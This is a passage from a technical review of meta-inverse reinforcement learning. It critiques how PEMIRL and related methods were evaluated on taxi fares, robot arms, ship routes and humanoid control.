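The baselines were MF-AIRL, the mean field version of AIRL, and PLIRL, which assumes that the agents cooperate. Over ten runs, the policies that PEMMFIRL's reward produced were close to the experts' in action probabilities and returns, while the baselines' policies were much further away. Neither baseline takes m as an input, so each had to fit one reward to two tasks, as pooled AIRL did in PEMIRL's experiments.

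The test draws m from the same two values used in training. At most, PEMMFIRL has to recognise which of two populations seen in training produced a demonstration. It learned the two rewards without labels, which is a real achievement, but the test did not include a new reward.

Even recognising the task type m may be hard from one trajectory, because the bonus for randomness makes experts on different tasks behave more alike. By a rough calculation for the virus task, healthy experts keep their distance about 50% of the time when the penalty for doing so is 0.5, and about 40% when it is 1. An observer who knew both policies perfectly could identify m from a 50-step trajectory only about four times out of five. Yang Chen's team set out to test whether PEMMFIRL recovers the task type, but reported no accuracy for the inferred m.

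Their description of the test doesn't make clear how much the results depended on the inference. The pseudocode infers m̂ from one demonstration and then trains a policy on r(s, a, μ, m̂), where r is the true reward. They probably meant the learned reward f, since they describe their results as measuring policies trained on f. Their formal goal has a similar flaw. Unlike PEMIRL's goal, it evaluates both r and f at the inferred m̂, so a system could meet it while mistaking one population for the other.

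### Taxi fares in Queens

For a real application, Yang Chen's team used a month of New York taxi records from part of Queens, divided into a grid of 100 areas. They started from an existing model of drivers' earnings, in which fares vary by area, and replaced its standard profit formula with a neural network that takes m as an input. They gave m two values, which they hoped would capture drivers' preferences, such as a preference for longer trips. Each simulated trajectory lasted ten hours, in five-minute steps.

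Under four different price caps, PEMMFIRL's policy raised drivers' average profit by 2.3% to 3.4%, or 11 to 16 cents per ride, compared with the optimal policy of the existing model. It also served 0.4% to 0.7% fewer passengers, and most of those lost wanted short trips.

These gains are weak evidence for the inferred reward. Yang Chen's team calculated profit with part of what PEMMFIRL learned, the network that depends on m. A policy trained to maximise a profit function should beat other policies on that function even if the function does not describe real drivers.

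The records also lack taxi identifiers, which are needed to infer a driver's preferences. Without them, the researchers couldn't tell which trips belonged to the same taxi, and it is unclear how they built ten-hour demonstrations for individual drivers. The model is also poorly suited to mixed preferences. Drivers with different values of m compete for the same passengers, but PEMMFIRL treats each value as a separate game with its own population.

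### What the extensions leave untested

Both methods inherit PEMIRL's inference network and its information term, but their tests leave out different parts of one-shot reward inference:

| | MH-AIRL | PEMMFIRL, simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks at test time | Yes, though doubtful in the kitchen | No |
| Task variable read from a demonstration | No, supplied | Yes, according to the pseudocode |
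| New policy trained on the learned reward | No | Yes |
| Environment changed after the demonstration | No | No |

A small additional experiment could fill part of the gap in MH-AIRL's evaluation. MH-AIRL already has a network that infers m from a trajectory, so the experimenters could apply that network to one demonstration of a new ant goal and run the trained policy with the inferred m. A return near 1,530 would indicate that the network had inferred the new goal correctly, but the experiment would not test the reward.

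PEMMFIRL would need a change to its method to handle a population with a new penalty for keeping a distance, such as 0.75, because its two labels select between only two learned rewards. A continuous m could represent the new penalty, but almost no two trajectories would then have the same value of m, so the weighted count that estimates μ would have to include trajectories with similar values.

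## Other ways to reuse earlier tasks, and how PEMIRL compares

PEMIRL uses a new demonstration only to choose a value of its task variable, m, and its reward network stays fixed after meta-training. An older approach adjusts the reward network on the new demonstrations. More recent methods train on known rewards, practise only on the new task, or reuse a large pretrained policy. Two studies from 2026 compared PEMIRL with other methods. It came last in one and gained nothing from its task variable in the other, but neither study tested whether it can infer a new goal from one demonstration.

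### Learning a starting point for the reward

Gradient-based meta-learning looks for starting parameters from which a little training on any one task achieves a lot. If L is the loss on a few demonstrations of a task, one training step of size α turns the starting parameters θ into

φ = θ − α∇L(θ).

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) chooses the starting parameters θ so that the adjusted parameters φ do well on other demonstrations of the same task, averaged over all the training tasks. This differs from choosing a θ that does well on average before any adjustment.

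Suppose the reward for turning left at a fork is the product of two parameters, u × v. The correct reward is +1 for task A and −1 for task B, and the loss is half the squared error. The starting points u = 1, v = 0 and u = 0.1, v = 0 both give a reward of 0, so they have the same average loss, and training on that loss favors neither. But one gradient step of size 1 from u = 1 gives +1 for A or −1 for B, while the same step from u = 0.1 gives only +0.01 or −0.01. MAML favors u = 1 because it minimizes the loss after the step.

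Reptile is an approximation that takes less computation because it doesn't differentiate through the training step. It trains on one task for several steps, moves the starting point part of the way to the result, and repeats this with another task.

In *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Habryka (2018) combined Reptile with AIRL. They tested it on a car in a valley with a flag on each hill, where reaching one flag earned 100 points and reaching the other lost 100. When the goal flag was always on the same side, plain AIRL already solved the task from a few demonstrations, so meta-learning could improve little. When the goal was a flag of a certain colour and the flags swapped sides at random, plain AIRL was unreliable even with 100 demonstrations. The meta-learned version failed too, because Reptile needs AIRL to make progress on each training task.

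Gleave and Habryka suspected that AIRL has trouble with experts who sometimes go left and sometimes right. Each of PEMIRL's tasks had one fixed goal or direction, so its experiments don't show whether it avoids this problem. Gleave and Habryka also found that new policies trained on the learned reward failed from most random starting weights, even when the policy trained alongside the reward did well.

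Their successful result came from a simpler method, which works only with known dynamics and finitely many states. In a grid of 81 squares, each task had its own table of rewards, and a penalty kept each table close to the average table. With 1,000 demonstrations of each of two related tasks, two demonstrations of a third were enough for a near-optimal policy in all five runs, while single-task learning needed at least 50.

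### Testing the adjusted reward in new surroundings

In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) applied MAML to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method they called MandRIL. They interpret the starting point that MAML learns as a prior, an assumption about which rewards are likely before seeing the new demonstrations, because a few training steps can't move the reward far from it. For a linear model, taking a few steps from the starting point is equivalent to using a Gaussian prior centred on it, but they acknowledge that the equivalence is only rough for deep networks.

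In their first experiment, an agent had to reach one object on a map while avoiding two others and preferring certain kinds of ground. The researchers gave the system demonstrations on one map, then rearranged the objects and tested the best policy for the inferred reward, so copying the demonstrated path would not work. With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL did better than all the alternatives, even when the objects had never appeared in meta-training. A reward trained from scratch did as well with about 20 demonstrations.

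One alternative, a reward network that takes the demonstration as an extra input, is close to PEMIRL's design. It did well on the original map but poorly after the rearrangement, which shows that taking a demonstration as input is not enough to produce a reward that transfers. The result doesn't show that PEMIRL would also fail, because this network had neither adversarial training nor a mutual information term.

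The second experiment took place in simulated houses. The agent had to go to an object or room, or pick up an object and take it somewhere. After meta-training on 1,004 tasks, it received five demonstrations of each new task. These are the success rates in houses that were not in the training data:

| | Navigation | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 12.0% | 3.7% |
| Reward trained from scratch | 89.9% | 48.1% |
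| Reward pretrained on the average loss | 89.7% | 38.3% |
| MandRIL before adjustment | 34.6% | 4.3% |
| MandRIL | 91.0% | 56.3% |

Meta-training helped mainly with pick and place, where it added 8 percentage points. Most of the success came from the new demonstrations, since a reward trained on them from scratch did almost as well. Xu and colleagues report overall success rates of 82.6% for MandRIL and 76.5% for training from scratch. However, the task proportions that reproduce the other methods' overall rates would give MandRIL only about 80%.

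In *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*, Wang, Li and Chan (2021) used Reptile to learn starting points for both of AIRL's networks, the reward and the policy. They trained on 3,000 demonstrations each of conservative and neutral lane changes, then adapted both networks to aggressive driving. About ten demonstrations and ten rounds of updates were enough for satisfactory driving. The adapted policy's distribution of top speeds differed from the expert's by 0.08, measured as the total difference between histograms. The difference was 0.18 for networks pretrained on both styles without meta-learning, and 0.27 for AIRL trained from scratch.

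Aggressive driving lies beyond the two training styles, so this experiment tests extrapolation, which PEMIRL's experiments do not. But Wang and colleagues measured the adapted policy and did not train a new one on the finished reward, so their result is evidence of fast imitation but does not show that the method recovered the reward.

In both studies, meta-learning beat pretraining on all the tasks together, but this may not hold in general. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) cites earlier work on ordinary reinforcement learning in which multi-task pretraining followed by fine-tuning matched or beat meta-learning while using less computation.

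### Adjusting the reward or choosing m

| | PEMIRL | MandRIL | Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training demonstrations grouped by task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrations of the new task | 1 | 5 in the houses | About 10 |
| Work to obtain the new reward | One pass through q | Up to 20 training steps | Ten rounds of practice and updates |
| Tests outside the training range | None | New objects and houses | A more aggressive style |
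| New policy tested on the finished reward | Yes | Yes | No |

PEMIRL infers a reward with the least computation, but this saves little overall because training a policy on that reward takes millions of steps. Each MandRIL training step requires solving a planning problem with known dynamics, so the method can't be used on most robots. Once MandRIL has inferred the reward, planning also produces the policy without any trial and error.

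Gradient-based methods have an advantage when the new task lies outside the training range. The guard in the earlier example walks to a gap to check whether it is clear. If no value of m stands for checking gaps, PEMIRL can't represent the guard's reward, however many demonstrations it gets. A gradient-based method can keep changing the reward network, so it could learn the right reward from enough demonstrations of the guard in different rooms.

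This advantage mostly disappears with a single demonstration. A few training steps leave the reward close to its starting point, so it still depends heavily on the earlier tasks. More steps would fit the recorded path more closely, but they can't show whether the guard cared about the gap or about the place where he stopped.

### Learning from tasks with known rewards

Known rewards for the training tasks can resolve some of this ambiguity. *Supervised Reward Inference* (SRI; Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to turn demonstrations into a task vector and another to predict the reward of any state from that vector. Both learn by regression on the true rewards. So if every training expert walked through a gap, that alone would not lead SRI to add a bonus for it.

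Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a suitable network, the predicted reward approaches the probability-weighted average of the rewards that could explain the demonstration. In the earlier example, a demonstration left an 80% chance of goal A and a 20% chance of goal B. If reaching the goal earns 1 point, SRI predicts 0.8 points at A and 0.2 at B, and a policy trained on this reward always goes to A. PEMIRL draws m at random from q, so even with a perfect q it would sometimes train a policy to go to B. If it used the most probable m instead, it would always train the policy to go to A, as SRI does.

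They tested SRI on a simulated robot arm that had to move an object to a goal. They usually trained it on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true rewards. In one experiment, the arm in the demonstrations only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. New policies trained on the inferred reward still moved the object 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true reward. The imitation baselines did not move it any closer.

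Copying a gesture can't move an object, so SRI must have inferred more than the recorded behaviour. But every task used the same kind of reward with a different goal position. With 1,280 training goals, SRI may only have had to locate the new goal among familiar ones. The same possibility is the main doubt about PEMIRL's maze experiment.

SRI also needs a lot of labelled data for harder tasks. When the demonstrations circled a wrong position, its policies moved the object 78% of the way with the full training set, but only 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. When the labelled states missed places a policy could reach, the policy sometimes exploited errors in the reward.

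Schwarzer and colleagues did not test PEMIRL. A comparison would be easy to set up in PEMIRL's own environments, because Yu and colleagues trained all their experts on known rewards. If the demonstrations were recordings of people instead, PEMIRL would have the advantage of not needing known rewards.

### Practising only on the new task

PEMIRL also has to practise in the environments of its training tasks. Liu and Zhang argue that recordings of other tasks are often easier to get than the environments themselves. For example, a company may have recordings of robots cleaning many rooms but no way to rebuild the rooms. Their method, MPG (Multitask discriminator Proximity-Guided IRL), uses recordings of other tasks but practises only in the new task's environment.

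MPG's reward has two parts. The first is the discriminator described earlier, d(τ, s, a), which classifies whether a step (s, a) fits the task in a demonstration τ. Because it is also trained to reject the policy's own steps, it may reject every available step when the policy is far from any demonstration, leaving the policy without guidance.

The second part fills this gap by estimating the distance p(s) from a state to the nearest demonstrated state. Training holds p at zero on the demonstrated states and pushes it up everywhere else, subject to

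p(sₜ) ≤ p(sₜ₊₁) + ζ

for every step that the policy has taken. If a state is one step away from the demonstration, p can be at most ζ, and if it is two steps away, p can be at most 2ζ. The estimate therefore grows until it matches the shortest route that the policy's experience contains. The full reward is

d(τ, sₜ, aₜ) + λ[p(sₜ) − p(sₜ₊₁)].

Liu and Zhang set ζ to 0.001 and λ to 100, so each step back towards the demonstration earns about 0.1. As with shaping, all the distances except the first and last cancel over a run, so the second part encourages the policy to end up near the demonstrated states without favouring any particular way of getting there. In their ablations, the two parts together worked better than either alone.

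The benchmark on which PEMIRL averaged 11.0% compared MPG with nine other methods. Seven of its nine tasks used a robot arm, for example to lock a door or pull a lever. With 2 to 25 demonstrations of each target task, it tests learning from a few demonstrations, not from one. These are five of the average success rates:

| | Where it practises | Policy starts from cloning | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
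| MPG | Target task | Yes | 81.2% |
| Cloning with a demonstration as input | Nowhere | It is a cloned policy | 40.7% |
| GAIL | Target task | Yes | 35.9% |
| Multi-task AIRL | Target task | Yes | 26.1% |
| PEMIRL | All tasks | No | 11.0% |

MPG had the highest success rate on eight of the nine tasks. The exception was the maze, where it reached 94.1% and a method that learns how close each state is to the goal reached 96.0%. MPG's lead shrinks when demonstrations are plentiful. With 200 demonstrations for each target task, it averaged 85% on five tasks, while three simpler methods averaged 70%.

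These figures measure the policy that MPG trained together with its reward. Liu and Zhang say this reward can't be used to train a new policy from scratch. MPG's results, like SMILe's, are therefore evidence of good imitation, but they don't show whether the method recovered a reward.

### Why PEMIRL came last

PEMIRL's success rate ranged from 0.7% on block stacking to 34.2% on opening a drawer. Liu and Zhang blame the fixed training budget, which was a handicap. In the robot-arm experiments, PEMIRL trained on ten other tasks as well as the target, while the other adversarial methods trained only on the target. If PEMIRL divided its training equally, the target task received only an eleventh of it.

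This can't be the whole explanation. The maze and block stacking each had only three other tasks, so the target's share would have been a quarter. Yet PEMIRL reached just 15.4% in the maze, and block stacking was its worst task.

The comparison with multi-task AIRL suggests that the training conditions contributed to PEMIRL's weaker results. In this benchmark, multi-task AIRL's discriminator takes a demonstration as input, unlike the pooled version that Yu and colleagues tested. Both methods could therefore distinguish the tasks, but multi-task AIRL did better on eight of the nine. It started from a cloned policy and practised only on the target task. PEMIRL, which ran from the MH-AIRL team's reimplementation, had neither advantage, although Liu and Zhang doubled the width of its networks to help it handle many tasks.

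A more basic problem is that the benchmark doesn't test PEMIRL on a held-out task. Liu and Zhang included the target task's demonstrations in PEMIRL's training data and balanced the sampling so that the target received enough training. PEMIRL never had to infer an unfamiliar task, and nobody trained a new policy on its finished reward. The low score is therefore almost no evidence about one-shot reward inference.

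SMILe was not among the nine baselines, though it would have coped better in principle with the robot-arm tasks' differing dynamics.

### Training new policies on PEMIRL's reward for ships

In their study of Arctic shipping, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues tested each finished reward by freezing it and training a new policy on it from scratch. They then measured how often the policy reached its destination on voyages by ships outside the training data.

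| Reward used to train the new policy | Destination reached |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 8.9% |
| Linear reward, same for all ships | 17.5% |
| PEMIRL, original code | 35.0% ± 24.0 |
| AIRL, researchers' version | 59.1% ± 1.1 |
| PEMIRL, researchers' version | 59.2% ± 5.2 |
| GAIL's discriminator | 61.7% ± 10.6 |
| AIRL with a state-only reward | 80.9% ± 6.1 |

Adding m made no difference to the success rate, but m had little opportunity to help in this test. The state already contained the distance and direction to the destination, so PEMIRL did not have to infer the goal from a demonstration. The variable could only capture a ship's habits, and a policy can reach port without them. The environment also stayed the same, which makes this an easier test than the moved-wall maze.

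The form of the reward mattered much more. AIRL did best when its reward depended only on the state, as in Fu and colleagues' experiments with the disabled ant. The researchers' own versions of AIRL and PEMIRL instead used the raw output of an ordinary discriminator as the reward, which probably explains why GAIL's discriminator did about as well. PEMIRL might have done better with both m and a state-only reward.

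The results for the original PEMIRL code show that a system can copy behaviour well without learning a usable reward. Its policy predicted the actions of unfamiliar ships better than any other reward-learning method in the study. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues attribute this to the cloning loss that Yu and colleagues added to the policy's training. But in one of the three runs, a new policy trained on the learned reward reached its destination only 9.3% of the time, hardly more often than random moves did.

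Adapting the code may have caused some of this failure. The code was written for continuous movements and runs of fixed length, so the researchers cut or padded every voyage to 100 steps and replaced the policy with one that chooses among a few directions.

In the researchers' own version, by contrast, the policy trained alongside the reward reached the destination only 4.2% of the time, while new policies trained on the same reward reached it 59.2% of the time. Judging PEMIRL by the policy trained alongside the reward, as Liu and Zhang did, can therefore make the reward look much worse than it is.

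Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also tested whether m helps when the state contains less information. They removed all nine facts about the ship from the state, which should have made m useful. AIRL without m still predicted the ships' actions better than PEMIRL did.

### One demonstration and a pretrained model

Many current methods for learning from one demonstration don't use a learned reward. *POIL* (2026) divides them into methods that learn a general policy from earlier data and methods that transfer the demonstrated movement directly to a new scene.

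*From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes how direct transfer usually works. The robot stores the demonstrated path relative to an object, locates the object in the new scene, and follows the same path relative to it. If a cup is 10 cm further to the right, the path shifts 10 cm to the right. With good computer vision, robots have learned thousands of behaviours this way from tens of hours of demonstrations. The robot needs no practice, but it has no reward to help it find another path if something blocks the way.

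Behaviour foundation models take the other approach. They learn a policy π(a|s, z) from large amounts of experience without rewards, where each value of the vector z produces a different behaviour. A second network B turns each state into a vector, and *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) gives three ways to use B to choose z:

- For a known reward, average r(s)B(s) over a sample of states.
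- For a goal state s, use B(s).
- For a demonstration, average B(s) over the states in it.

None of these requires further training. *BFM-Zero* (2025) uses such a model to control a humanoid robot, and the same pretrained policy can follow a recorded motion or maximise a reward the user supplies.

The formula for a demonstration gives the same z as assuming that each state's reward is the share of time the demonstration spends there, divided by that state's share of the pretraining data. For example, if a demonstration spends 60% of its time in a doorway that makes up 6% of the data, and 40% in a hall that makes up 40%, the doorway has a reward of 10 and the hall has a reward of 1.

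Unlike SMILe's score, this implied reward doesn't disappear when the policy matches the expert, because the pretraining data stays fixed. But it rewards being where the demonstrator was, and the model doesn't infer why the demonstrator went there. If the demonstrator took a detour around a wall, the states on the detour keep their reward after the wall moves.

These models also depend on their pretraining data. In theory, a model with unlimited capacity and data from every state can learn the best policy for any reward. If the data covers the states poorly, the model tends to collapse to a few behaviours.

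In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that behaviour foundation models can adapt to new rewards in one fixed environment but fail when they have to learn across several. They tested models on a simulated humanoid that had to follow recorded motions in wind and gravity outside the training range. The average error in joint positions was 195 for a model trained without variation and 152 for one trained on varied conditions. Adding a network that infers the current dynamics from recent experience reduced the error to 146.

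None of these experiments included PEMIRL. In the moved-wall maze, a behaviour foundation model would have the same difficulty as PEMIRL's original policy unless its pretraining had covered such walls. PEMIRL's reward can train a policy for a wall absent from the training data, though only with a lot of further practice.
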